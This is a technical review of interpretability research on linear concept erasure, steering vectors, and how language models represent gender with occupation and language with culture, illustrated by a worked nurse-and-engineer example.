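Belrose and colleagues proved why the difference of means is the right direction. No linear classifier can predict a concept better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when the groups have the same average vector. The average score that a linear classifier gives a group is the score of the group's average vector. If the averages are equal, the scores are the same on average for women and men, and with a convex loss, any variation around that average can only make the loss worse. (A convex loss is one that grows at a constant or increasing rate as a prediction gets further from the truth. The usual training losses are convex.)

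Many edits make the averages equal. Belrose and colleagues derived the one that changes the vectors least, in mean squared distance, and called it LEACE, for "least-squares concept erasure". For a concept with two values, it is

r(x) = x − [d · Σ⁻¹(x − μ) / (d · Σ⁻¹d)] d

where d is the difference of means, μ the average of all the vectors and Σ their covariance matrix. The fraction in brackets is a linear probe's estimate of how much of the concept the vector contains, and LEACE subtracts that amount along d. It is equivalent to whitening the vectors, projecting out the difference of means and undoing the whitening.

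In the nurse example without noise, d is u + 0.6v and the fraction is W − 0.5, so LEACE subtracts (W − 0.5)(u + 0.6v). Every sentence then has the same value along u, and its value along v is Z − 0.6W plus a constant. The mean squared change is 0.34, compared with 0.38 for projecting out u + 0.6v without whitening.

| Sentence about a | Number | After deleting u | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 400 | 1 | 0.4 |
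| Female engineer | 100 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Male nurse | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Male engineer | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Average for women | | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average for men | | 0.2 | 0.2 |

After LEACE, the average value is 0.2 for both genders. Female nurses have a value of 0.4, male nurses 1, female engineers −0.6 and male engineers 0. Occupation is still readable because every nurse's value is higher than every engineer's. A nonlinear classifier can also recover gender perfectly, because the four values are all different.

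The simple threshold rule "female if the value is above 0.2" is still right for 800 of the 1,000 sentences, because it in effect predicts gender from occupation. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about convex losses rather than accuracy. The 400 female nurses are only 0.2 above the threshold, but the 100 male nurses are 0.8 above it, so in training the few large errors cancel out the many small successes. Belrose and colleagues also note that one classifier's output probabilities can leak the erased concept to a second classifier stacked on top of it.

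Erasure and steering therefore need different directions. Equalizing the averages requires removing u + 0.6v, which is a poor steering vector because it also changes occupation. Steering along u changes only gender, but deleting u leaves gender 80% predictable. A good erasure direction is not evidence that the model represents the concept along that direction.

### Erasure in language models

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT's vectors for short online biographies labelled with gender and profession. After erasure, a linear classifier could not predict gender better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gender gap, the difference between women and men in how often a classifier correctly predicts their profession, fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

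However, when they fitted the profession classifier again on the erased vectors, the gap rose to 0.158 and accuracy rose slightly to 78.1%. The theorem allows this because it guarantees equal averages for all women and all men, but not for the women and men within one profession. The nurse example also has a gap after erasure, since with a little noise a classifier would mistake female nurses (0.4) for engineers more often than it would male nurses (1).

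"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" also reports experiments that erase parts of speech at every layer of several language models. Doing this with LEACE raised the loss of LLaMA-7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it unchanged. With an older method that doesn't adjust for correlations between features, the loss rose to 3.24. A researcher who used only the older method would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech. The choice of method can also affect conclusions about where a model uses a concept. In BERT, LEACE had its largest effect at layer 11 and repeated projection at layer 6.

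### Measuring erasure without the correlation

If deleting u removes everything the model represents about gender, a good measure should count it as a complete success, but it fails tests that try to predict gender from what remains. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with an invented language model that only ever produces the verb forms "goes" (70% of the time) and "walk" (30%). One axis of its vectors encodes singular or plural, and another encodes which verb it is. Deleting the number axis is the correct way to erase number. But number can still be predicted from the verb, because "go" is always singular and "walk" always plural, so 0.88 bits of information about number remain. Removing that information would require deleting the verb as well.

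Their solution is to measure what they call counterfactual mutual information:

1. Sample text from the model and save its context vectors.
2. Split each vector into the part along the proposed concept direction and the rest.
3. Combine the rest of one vector with the concept part of another, chosen independently. This breaks the correlation between the two parts.
4. Compute the model's next-word probabilities from the combined vectors, and measure how much the rest reveals about the concept value of the next word.

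In the nurse example, occupation carries 0.28 bits of information about gender in the original sentences. Suppose the model's choice between "he" and "she" depends only on the vector's component along u. If the proposed direction is u, occupation carries no information about the pronoun after the parts are recombined at random, so the measure is zero. If the proposed direction is u + 0.6v, the rest of the vector lies along −0.6u + v. This contains some of u, so it still affects the pronoun and the measure is above zero. The counterfactual measure therefore favours the direction that steers selectively over the one that erases best. Because it uses combined vectors that might never occur in real text, it depends on the model's behaviour for unusual inputs.

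Guerner and colleagues used LEACE to find directions for verb number in English, grammatical gender in French and sentiment about four aspects of restaurants. By the counterfactual measure, erasing number removed 78% of the information about it in GPT-2 and 76% in Llama 2. Erasing French grammatical gender, a property of nouns and adjectives rather than people, removed 57%. The average across all concepts and models was 64%. For sentiment, the ordinary measure typically gave a much lower percentage removed than the counterfactual one, which suggests that much of what remained after erasure was information from correlated features.

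They then replaced the concept part of a vector with one from a different context. For English verbs, this made the model choose the intended form, singular or plural, almost as reliably as it normally chooses the correct one. For French gender, it worked worse than simply erasing the concept, which they attribute to the French model's small size. They could not determine whether information remained because LEACE relies on correlations or because the concept is encoded nonlinearly. They also did not search for the direction that does best on their measure, because the computation is intractable.

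### Turning the erased vectors back into text

Converting the edited vectors back into sentences is another way to find out what an erasure removed. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues did this with the same kind of labelled biographies in *Intervention Lens* (2024). They trained a model to reconstruct a biography from its vector, then applied it to vectors from which LEACE had erased gender.

In the nurse example, LEACE moves the vectors of all women 0.3 away from "nurse" and those of all men 0.3 towards it, so occupation should shift too. The reconstructed biographies changed in a similar way. Women's biographies lost words such as "classrooms", "compassion" and "babies" and gained "authority" and "adventure". Men's lost "elite" and "direction" and gained "colleagues", "happy" and "teach".

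The erased biographies were not neutral, either. Human annotators identified 85% of the original women's biographies as about women and 11% as about men. After erasure, they identified 26% as about women and 66% as about men, and found the gender unclear in only 8%. Even when the average vectors for the two genders are equal, a model writing a sentence from an ambiguous vector may still have to choose between "he" and "she".

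Avitan and colleagues also used a method that moves vectors from one gender to the other by matching the averages and covariances of the two groups. Moving vectors from female to male made "developer" more frequent, and the reverse made "maternal" and "domestic" more frequent. Reconstructed biographies of male doctors often lost "Dr." and gained "Ms". The groups' averages differ in everything correlated with gender, so matching them also transfers the stereotypes.

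The reconstruction model makes mistakes, such as changing numbers and places. Avitan and colleagues allowed for this by comparing the edited texts with reconstructions of unedited vectors, but they concede that the reconstruction may still have caused some of the changes. The words listed are the ones that changed most, so they don't show how much a typical biography changed.

### Erasing gender within each occupation

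Recent work has shifted from how to erase a concept to what erasure should mean when another concept must be preserved. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of inferring a sensitive attribute. Imputation is guessing a person's gender from the statistics of their occupation alone. Conditional leakage is whatever the vector reveals beyond that. Deleting u removes conditional leakage but still allows imputation. LEACE prevents a linear probe from learning gender overall, but it leaves conditional leakage. Among the nurses in the table, the women have a value of 0.4 and the men 1, so the value perfectly reveals a nurse's gender.

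He and colleagues prove that no edit can avoid both problems for linear probes if the concepts are correlated and the vectors still distinguish the occupations on average. The nurse example shows why. If the women and men within each occupation have the same average vector, the average for all women is 0.8 times the nurse average plus 0.2 times the engineer average, and the average for all men is 0.2 times the nurse average plus 0.8 times the engineer average. The difference between the women's and men's averages is then 0.6 times the difference between the nurse and engineer averages. It is zero only if nurses and engineers also have the same average, in which case a linear probe could not read occupation.

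SPLINCE tries to protect the second concept by equalizing the averages while preserving the covariance between the vectors and occupation. In the nurse example, SPLINCE also removes u + 0.6v, so it again leaves a multiple of Z − 0.6W. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) derives LEACE and SPLINCE as special cases of one framework. According to He and colleagues, linear classifiers retrained without a penalty on their weights make the same predictions whether LEACE or SPLINCE was applied.

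Their own method, TC-LEACE, equalizes the average vectors for women and men within each occupation, but not overall. In the nurse example, it removes u, and what remains depends only on occupation. But because it changes the vectors as little as possible, it sets the gender coordinate to the value that occupation predicts, 0.8 for every nurse and 0.2 for every engineer. A language model given these vectors might treat every nurse as probably female.

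He and colleagues tested the methods on image models, using 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA and a set of chest X-rays. On CelebA, LEACE left conditional leakage in all four models they tried. In the X-rays, the sensitive attribute was a chest tube, and the task was to detect a collapsed lung. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. TC-LEACE recovered most of the linear accuracy on this task that LEACE had lost. It did not hide the tube better than LEACE, but its conditional leakage was within a margin of LEACE's that they had fixed beforehand.

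TC-LEACE needs labels for both concepts when it is fitted, and its guarantee covers only linear probes on the data used for fitting. Belrose and colleagues report that erasure methods built to defeat one family of nonlinear classifiers don't generalize well to others. They conjecture that no tractable edit can stop every nonlinear classifier from detecting a concept without damaging the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

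## Gender and occupation inside large language models

A language model trained on correlated text may guess that an unnamed nurse is probably a woman. In the invented sentences about nurses and engineers, the correct probability that a nurse is a woman is 0.8. A model can make this guess even if its directions for gender and occupation are orthogonal. Many studies of gender bias measure such guesses, but these measurements don't show whether the two directions overlap.

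### Inferring gender or sharing a direction

Suppose again that gender moves a model's vector along u and occupation moves it along v, at right angles to u. "The nurse said that" leaves gender open, and the model might record a 0.8 probability that the nurse is a woman as 0.8 units along u. Its vector is then 0.8u + v, while the vector for "The engineer said that" is 0.2u. The nurse's vector is 0.6 units further along u only because the model infers gender from occupation.

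Suppose a model's occupation and gender concepts share a direction, so that changing "engineer" to "nurse" always adds v + 0.6u, where v represents occupation and u represents gender. The gender readings for the two sentences would differ by 0.6, just as they would in a model that infers gender from occupation. The two models behave differently only when the text makes the person's gender clear. In "He told us he was a nurse", a model that infers gender should not shift towards female, but a shared direction still adds 0.6.

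| Measurement | Inference, orthogonal directions | Shared direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gender reading after "nurse" instead of "engineer", gender not stated | Rises | Rises |
| The same, but the text states "he" | Unchanged | Rises |
| Predicted occupation after steering gender, occupation not stated | Can change | Can change |
| The same, but the text states the occupation | Unchanged | Can change |
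| Angle between directions, each estimated with the other concept stated | 90 degrees | Oblique |

The third row may be surprising. Researchers usually steer in a middle layer, and later layers can use the edited vector to infer other attributes. A model steered towards "female" and then asked for a person's job may answer "nurse" for the same reason it would after reading "she".

The distinction is harder to draw if a model stores evidence as log odds, because log odds from independent clues add up. Changing "engineer" to "nurse" would then add ln 16, or about 2.77, to the gender reading in every sentence, including sentences about "he". The directions would overlap, but only because the model sums the evidence. The more useful test would then be whether the shift changes the model's answers once the text has stated the gender.

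### How an occupation changes the gender reading of a name

*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of the two concepts in current models. It covers four open models with between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. To find a gender direction, An and colleagues took nine of the ten word pairs from the 2016 work on word embeddings, leaving out "Mary" and "John" because they wanted to test the direction on names. They collected 3,000 Wikipedia sentences for each word and made a copy of each with the word swapped for its partner. "She" and "he" therefore appear in the same 6,000 sentences, so any mention of nursing in the surrounding text cancels out.

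As in the 2016 work, they used the first principal component of the differences as the gender direction. It explained 32–42% of the variance, depending on the model. If the nine differences were unrelated and equal in length, each component would explain about 11%, so the pairs clearly have something in common, but they also differ in many other ways.

One check was to predict whether each of 470 first names belongs mostly to women in US records. In Llama, the reading along the gender direction alone gave 75.2% accuracy, compared with 75.5% for the whole vector. The single direction did worse than the whole vector in Mistral (67.8% against 74.0%) and better in OLMo (80.6% against 76.6%). A classifier given thousands of numbers and only about 330 training names can easily overfit, which may explain the OLMo result. Random directions gave 47–56% accuracy.

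An and colleagues next gave each name one of 28 occupations and asked the model whether the person was male or female. The prompt mentions the name before and after the occupation, which can affect only the later mention. Among names with a similar share of women, female-dominated occupations made the gender reading more feminine and male-dominated ones made it more masculine. The probability of the answer "female" moved in the same direction. Strongly gendered names mostly kept their gender, except in OLMo.

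Combining the evidence correctly would produce this pattern. In the invented table, a nurse is four times as likely to be a woman as a man. If the name and the occupation are independent clues, then for a name that women and men share equally, the probability of "female" is 80% for a nurse and 20% for an engineer. For a name with 99% female bearers, it is 99.7% for a nurse and 96.1% for an engineer. But a shared direction could also produce the pattern, because adding a fixed amount to an extreme reading barely changes the probability. OLMo may have a larger overlap between the concepts, or it may give occupation too much weight.

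### From a name to a predicted occupation

An and colleagues also tested the reverse influence, from gender to occupation. They took 270 online biographies for each of the 28 occupations, half about women and half about men, and removed the names and gendered pronouns. They then inserted each of the 470 names into every biography and asked the models for the person's occupation. This took about 3.55 million prompts per model, and over 12 million in total. Because every biography appears with every name, the names give no information about the right answer, so any effect they have on accuracy comes from the model.

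For each occupation, the researchers correlated the femininity of the names with how often the model identified the occupation correctly. In Llama, the correlation was 0.68 for dietitian, a mostly female occupation, and −0.55 for pastor, a mostly male one. One biography describes a writer of daily devotions for sports fans. Llama labelled this person a pastor when the name was Luis or Logan, and a journalist when it was Alejandra or Khadijah. The correlations measure how consistently accuracy changes with the femininity of the name, not how much it changes, so even a small change can give a high correlation.

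If the model's internal gender reading of a name drives these errors, it should predict them. For each occupation, An and colleagues computed a second correlation, between the name's position along the gender direction and the probability that the model gave the correct occupation. Across the 28 occupations, the two sets of correlations agreed moderately well in Llama (a rank correlation of 0.61) and better in Mistral (0.76), OLMo (0.86) and Phi (0.90). The internal reading still missed some biases in the models' answers, for example for nurse and journalist, and suggested biases for physician and accountant that the answers did not show. They conclude that it isn't yet a reliable way to detect bias, which seems right for individual occupations, although the overall link is not weak.

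Names also differ in ethnicity and rarity, which could affect both correlations. More importantly, a model could go from a feminine name to "dietitian" by inference alone. The study never estimates a direction for occupation, so it doesn't measure the angle between the two concepts. Its gender direction may also contain some occupation information, because the matched sentences control for correlations in the surrounding text but not for what a model infers from the word "she" itself.

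### Gender, race, class and competence

A model might associate gender with competence as well as with particular occupations. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for an association between gender and competence in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They wrote expert sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and novice sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic", and used the difference between the models' mean representations of the two sets as an expertise direction. They then gave the models 100 questions from each of 20 professions, adding a remark such as "For reference, I'm a woman" and sometimes the user's profession. They measured where the model's representation fell along the expertise direction and the reading level of its answer, since people tend to use simpler language with a novice.

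As one would expect, the expertise reading was higher for users in a relevant profession and for adults than for children. It was also higher for college graduates, except in Gemma-2-2B.

According to the abstract, gender, race and socioeconomic status also change the reading, even where the answers show no disparity. The detailed results are weaker for gender and race. Gemma-2-2B had higher readings for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users, and Gemma-2-9B had high readings for Black and Hispanic users, but there were no significant differences by gender or race according to the caption to the main comparison. For socioeconomic status, which Fuentes and Mueller represent as high or low income, the reading levels of the answers also differed, so that bias was not hidden. Gender gaps appeared within some professions, but they varied between professions and models.

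Stating the user's profession resembles the second row of the table above, because it supplies much of the information that a model might otherwise infer from demographics. It usually narrowed the differences between demographic groups in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, as expected if the models were inferring that information. In Gemma-2-9B it often widened them, which inference doesn't explain. But a profession doesn't fully determine how competent someone is, and differences that weren't significant to begin with are a poor basis for choosing between the two explanations.

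To test whether the expertise direction affects decisions, Fuentes and Mueller asked the models whether to hire candidates for an IT job, using 111 résumés with names that suggested a gender and a race. They then steered the models along the expertise direction. These are the percentages of candidates hired:

| Model | Steered towards expert | No steering | Steered towards novice |
|---|---|---|---|
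| Gemma-2-2B | 74.6% | 49.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.4% | 78.4% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.9% | 95.3% | 41.2% |

Steering can clearly change hiring decisions, but it is less clear that the differences that occur without steering do. In the question task, the usual dose was five times the expertise vector, or five times the average gap between the expert and novice sentences. Demographic differences are probably much smaller. In Llama, rejected candidates had slightly higher expertise readings than accepted ones, so the reading doesn't explain the model's ordinary decisions. Neither hiring rates nor expertise readings differed significantly by gender or race in this task.

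The direction may also represent more than expertise. Fuentes and Mueller built vectors for other qualities, such as leadership, adaptability and collaboration, and most had high cosine similarity with one another and with the expertise vector. Steering Llama towards collaboration raised its hiring rate to 100%. A general representation of a good employee would explain these results about as well as a specific representation of competence.

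### Pictures that leave gender open

A model may also leave gender unstated when it would guess one if it had to. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) studied this in four models that take both pictures and text, using 60 generated pictures of faceless or obscured people for each of 15 occupations. When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the models used gender-neutral language almost every time. The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes assigned a gender, usually male.

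They then asked the models to guess in one word whether the person was male or female. The last column gives the range across the four models.

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Model guessed "male" |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5.1% | 100% |
| Scientist | 49.4% | 88–98% |
| Nurse | 87.3% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92.0% | 88–97% |
| Babysitter | 93.2% | 72–97% |
| Preschool teacher | 97.1% | 40–73% |
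| Makeup artist | 98.0% | 12–40% |

These guesses are not accurate inferences from workforce statistics, which would lead a model to label nearly every hairdresser female. But a one-word answer can exaggerate a slight preference. A model that assigns "male" a 55% probability for every picture and always gives its most probable answer will answer "male" every time.

To see what the models represented internally, Marin-Llobet and colleagues compared the vector for each patch of a picture with the vectors of gendered words, and counted how many of the 20 nearest words were female. For florists, preschool teachers and hairdressers, the middle layers leaned female, but the lean shrank or disappeared in the last layers. A version of one model without assistant training showed the same pattern more mildly, so assistant training doesn't seem to be the source. When the researchers gave the model only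 the occupation's name, the female lean grew towards the last layers.

The interventions on Qwen2-VL are the best evidence in this group that a gender direction affects a model's answers. Removing a direction built from gendered words at layer 16 lowered the share of "female" answers from 65% to 30% for nurses and from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers, while firefighters stayed at 0%. These figures come from only 20 pictures per occupation. Adding a direction built from the difference between pictures of visible women and visible men raised the share of "female" answers from about 22% to 100%, averaged over three occupations, while a random vector of the same length had almost no effect. But both tests measured only the model's answer about gender, so we don't know whether it still recognized the occupation. The second direction may also have included clothing or setting, since pink scrubs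 more than doubled the internal female lean for nurses compared with blue ones.

Not all language models have this male default. According to *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), women made up more than 80% of the characters in model-written stories for 35 of 106 occupations, and men did so for only 5. A model's default gender is different from the correlation between gender and occupation. One model could make 95% of its nurses and 70% of its engineers female, and another 60% and 10%. The first has a female default and the second leans male, but in both, a nurse is more likely to be a woman than an engineer is.

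### The missing angle

Published measurements of the angle between a gender direction and an occupation direction in a large language model are hard to find, and none of the studies above reports one. *SCALEX* (2025) makes a related measurement in image generators, comparing the internal vector for a gender-neutral prompt about a profession with the vectors for the prompt's female and male versions. In two versions of Stable Diffusion, professions whose neutral prompt was further from the female version had fewer women in the generated pictures.

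This distance measures the generator's default, which can be strongly gendered even if the directions are orthogonal, as u and v are in the example with inference only. There, the neutral nurse is at 0.8u + v, the female nurse at u + v and the male nurse at v. The neutral nurse's cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) is about 0.01 from the female nurse and 0.22 from the male nurse.

Few tests steer gender and measure occupation. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) come close in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*. They asked eight chat models to name the gender in a sentence, then built a gender direction by comparing the sentences that drew "female" answers with those that drew "male" ones, giving more weight to confident answers. Removing each input's component along this direction reduced the average gap between the probabilities of female and male answers in all eight models, including from 0.65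 to 0.02 in Mistral-Nemo-12B.

The method was then applied to two other tasks. In one, a model fills in a pronoun in sentences such as one about a surgeon reassuring a patient. In the other, a model says what a named person does for work in a given industry, and the job titles are counted for female, male and neutral names. The second task measures the effect of a gender intervention on occupation, but the prompts don't state the occupation. A smaller gap in job titles could therefore mean that the model had lost the gender information it used to infer occupations, or that the intervention had removed part of an occupation direction. The second explanation is plausible because the training sentences include stereotyped adjectives and the gender direction reflects whatever made the models guess a gender.

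*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a stricter test. Its benchmark for Llama2-7B includes 799 occupations, each with a typical duty, industry, work location and gender bias. A method has to find a part of the internal vector that represents only one attribute. The test replaces that part with its value from another occupation, and checks that the chosen attribute changes and the others stay the same. The score is the average of the two success rates. Doing nothing scores 0.5, because it preserves the other attributes but never changes the target, so only scores well above 0.5 are evidence of separation. However, "gender bias" here describes an occupation, not the gender of a particular person, so separating it from "duty" would not show that the model can represent a male nurse as easily as a female one.

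A gender vector's success at steering a model would not determine its angle with an occupation vector. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well. Two gender vectors could likewise both change "he" to "she" but make different angles with the same occupation vector.

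To measure the angle between the gender and occupation directions directly, one could estimate both from balanced sentences that state both concepts, such as "He is a nurse and". Repeating this with several sentence templates would show how much the angle depends on wording. Steering along each direction while the text states the other concept would then show whether an oblique angle affects the model's answers.

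## Language and cultural content

Text in Turkish mentions Turkish cities, dishes and holidays far more often than text in English does. But people can write about anything in any language. A Turkish newspaper can explain Thanksgiving, for example. Language and culture are therefore strongly correlated but causally separable. A few words are usually enough to identify a text's language, but the culture it assumes may remain unclear. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) uses the question "What is the emergency number?", whose answer depends on the country. If the question doesn't name a country, its language is the only clue.

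If a model represents language and culture separately, one vector should change the language of its answers without changing their content. Another should change the country whose customs the answers assume, without changing the language. As with gender and occupation, the test is reliable only if the text states the concept that should stay fixed. If the text doesn't state the country, a model may infer it from the language and give the Turkish emergency number to someone who asks in Turkish, as most users would want.

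### When only the language implies the culture

Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) found in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* that models often fail to infer cultural context from the language of a prompt. When they asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered orange, but when they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green, the usual colour there.

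The dataset used to measure the problem contains nearly 12,000 questions with two possible answers, one American and one from Turkey, Russia, France or Bangladesh. One question asks which city the user probably lives in and offers Chicago and Istanbul. The study compared a model's accuracy when the question was in English and included a statement such as "I live in Turkey" with its accuracy when the question was in Turkish and did not mention the country.

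Stating the country usually raised accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. The largest gap, 68 points, was for Bengali in Aya-8B, a model built to be multilingual. Larger models had smaller gaps (22 points for Gemma-2-27B, 35 for Gemma-2-9B). The comparison changes both the language and the context, so some of the gap may arise because models work better in English. But adding one word from the culture before the question, such as the name of a dish or a currency, closed much of the gap, so the models did have the knowledge.

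Without cultural context, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities. Declining is arguably the right response when a user asks where they live.

### One vector for each culture

Veselovsky and colleagues then looked for culture vectors in Gemma-2-9B. For each country, they averaged the model's internal vectors for prompts that stated the country and subtracted the average for the same prompts without that statement. Both sets of prompts are in the same language, so the difference should contain little information about language. The researchers added this difference to one of the model's later layers while the model answered questions that did not state the country. The table shows how often the model chose the local answer, where guessing would give 50%.

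| Country | Language only | Country's own vector | Average of the other countries' vectors | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.1% | 77.7% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| France | 59.7% | 67.2% | 63.8% | 89.5% |
| Russia | 55.1% | 74.4% | 69.1% | 85.8% |
| Turkey | 56.0% | 70.1% | 67.8% | 91.3% |
| United States | 59.9% | 74.3% | 66.4% | 89.5% |

On average, a country's own vector recovered 47% of the gap between the "language only" and "country stated" columns. It recovered 63% for Russia but only 25% for France. These figures may be somewhat high, because Veselovsky and colleagues report the layer and steering strength that worked best for each culture.

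The average of the other countries' vectors, called the universal vector, recovered 28%. Because there were only two options, one of them always American, this vector could work simply by pushing the model away from the American answer. The American row fits this explanation, since the universal vector worked best there when subtracted.

Veselovsky and colleagues therefore repeated the test with five options, one from each culture. The universal vector raised the average share of local answers from 29% to 44%, compared with 54% for a country's own vector and 87% for stating the country. Adding it also raised the share of American answers to English questions from 22% to 37%, which a vector that only meant "not American" could not do. Part of the vector may make the model answer for the place the prompt comes from, though they call their evidence for a universal vector preliminary.

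Steering with the culture vectors seems to change the cultural content of a response but not its language. When Veselovsky and colleagues asked in English for "a recipe for a local dish", the steered model still wrote in English, but the dishes changed. The Russian vector produced a borscht that the model labelled Ukrainian, and the Turkish vector produced a dip that it labelled Syrian. Steering therefore seems to produce dishes from the right region but not always the right country, although these are only a few samples. Vectors computed from English prompts also produced more local answers to questions in other languages.

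Another vector came from subtracting English prompts from their translations, which changes the language instead of stating a country. It raised the share of local answers by 8 points on average, compared with 16 points for the vectors built from stated countries. If the language and culture directions overlapped heavily, the language vector should have raised the share more. But the questions were already in the local language, which may have limited the vector's effect.

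Other methods also find cultural information that does not depend on language. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (Khanuja, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a linear probe on Gemma-2-9B identified which of 22 countries an English sentence was about, with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 53%, compared with 4.5% for guessing. When creative-writing prompts did not mention a country, about 60% of the responses most resembled the model's representation of the US or the UK. Khanuja and colleagues steered the model with sparse autoencoder features that were informative about the country. In 48% of comparisons, AI judges found the steered text more faithful to the intended culture than text from prompts that named the country, and in 24% they found it less faithful.

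*Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) identifies the neurons that respond to a culture, then discards those that also respond to its language. This step guarantees that the remaining neurons don't overlap with the language neurons, so the more informative result is that many neurons remain.

### Language vectors from parallel text

One could estimate a language direction by subtracting the average vector of English text from that of Turkish text. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 80% of the Turkish sentences and 5% of the English ones are about Turkish culture. If u is the language direction and v is the culture direction, the difference of means is u + 0.75v. Steering with this difference would push the text toward both the Turkish language and Turkish culture.

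Parallel text, in which the same sentences appear in several languages, removes this leakage. The share of sentences about Turkey is the same in every language, so the difference between languages is u. Translators have already produced such text for hundreds of languages, whereas text pairs that differ in gender but not occupation take special effort to create.

Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, used FLORES-200, a collection of sentences in 200 languages, to stop models from answering in the wrong language. For each language, they averaged a model's internal vectors over all the sentences in that language, then subtracted the mean of these averages across languages. That mean represents the shared content, and the remainder is the language vector. To switch an answer from French to German, they added the German vector and subtracted the French one.

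In a test with mostly non-English prompts that asked for an answer in another language, steering raised the share of lines Llama-3.1-8B wrote in the requested language from 33% to 94%. For both Llama and Gemma-2-2B, steering alone worked better than only naming the language in the prompt.

Sterz and colleagues checked whether steering damaged the content by giving Llama general-knowledge questions in five languages and steering it towards the language of each question. Accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points. This is a mild test, because the model was already working in that language. It would also miss a cultural shift, since most of the questions have the same answer everywhere. The researchers did not test whether their Turkish vector makes a model assume that the user lives in Turkey.

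### What translations leave out

Translations differ from text originally written in a language. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) notes that multilingual datasets are often translations from English. A direction for Turkish estimated from such a dataset describes how the model represents Turkish versions of text written for other readers. If the model represents Turkish slightly differently in a story about a village wedding in Anatolia, the estimate will miss the difference. Checking for this kind of interaction between language and content is also hard, because it requires many sentences about Turkish life in other languages and many about foreign life in Turkish.

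Matching the content of translations also doesn't control what the model infers from the language. Turkish words are evidence about where the reader lives, just as a pronoun is evidence about a person's occupation, so the average difference between translations may include some cultural information.

Han and colleagues found that a language vector computed from matched text can affect a model's answers to cultural questions. They studied four ways of making a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model treat other languages more like English. One was to take the average difference between the model's vectors for English questions and for their translations, and add it to the model's vectors. They tested the model in six languages on academic questions and on questions about everyday life, such as local customs. They removed the country's name from the everyday-life questions.

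All four methods improved average accuracy on the academic questions but reduced it on the cultural ones. The English vector raised the academic score by only 0.3 points. A method that trains the model to prefer answers in the language of the question raised it by 1.9 points but lowered the cultural score by 3.4 points.

These losses don't prove that the English vector contains a culture component. The questions didn't name a country, so steering may only have weakened the evidence that the user was writing in Korean. Repeating the test with the country stated would help distinguish these explanations. Han and colleagues also found that steering worked best in the middle layers for the academic questions and in deeper layers for the cultural ones. Steering at both depths improved both scores but did not remove the trade-off.

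### Do models choose words in English first?

If a model works out what to say in English and then translates it, the content of a Turkish answer might be separate from its language but still biased towards English. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) tested whether models do this in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* They used the logit lens, which scores a vector from a middle layer against the output word vectors, as if it were the final context vector. They had each model generate 720 sentences and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the middle layers before the model produced the word.

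For Mandarin, it did so for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, the most multilingual of the four. Mandarin gives the clearest evidence because some words in the European languages studied are spelled the same as in English. English equivalents were common for nouns and verbs but, at least in Llama and Aya, rare for words such as "the" and "on". Steering towards a topic also worked better with vectors from English sentences than with vectors from sentences in the output language.

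In another experiment, Schut and colleagues blended a model's vectors for the same fact in two languages, such as "the capital of Canada" in English and Dutch. The blends' accuracy was generally between the accuracies for the two languages, so mixing the languages did not destroy the fact, as one would expect if each vector is the sum of one part for the fact and one for the language. *Separating Syntax from Language* describes similar evidence from a 2025 experiment in which researchers changed the language and the concept independently by swapping internal vectors between prompts.

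Whether language models appear to think in English depends partly on the measurement method. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared several methods on the same internal vectors, in up to 12 models and 27 languages. The logit lens detected much more English than a method that matches each vector to the language whose typical vectors are closest. With the second method, the closest language was often that of the task, even in middle layers. A vector may be closest to typical Turkish vectors and still have a high logit lens score for an English word. The results differed most for moderately multilingual models and less for the most multilingual ones.

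The language a model uses internally also depends on its training text. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) reports earlier findings that Llama models, trained mostly on English text, pass through English, while models adapted to Japanese default to Japanese. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) found that in LLaMA3-8B, representations of the languages it studied started in separate regions, moved towards a shared region near English in the middle layers, and separated again at the end. Japanese and Korean did not fully join the shared region.

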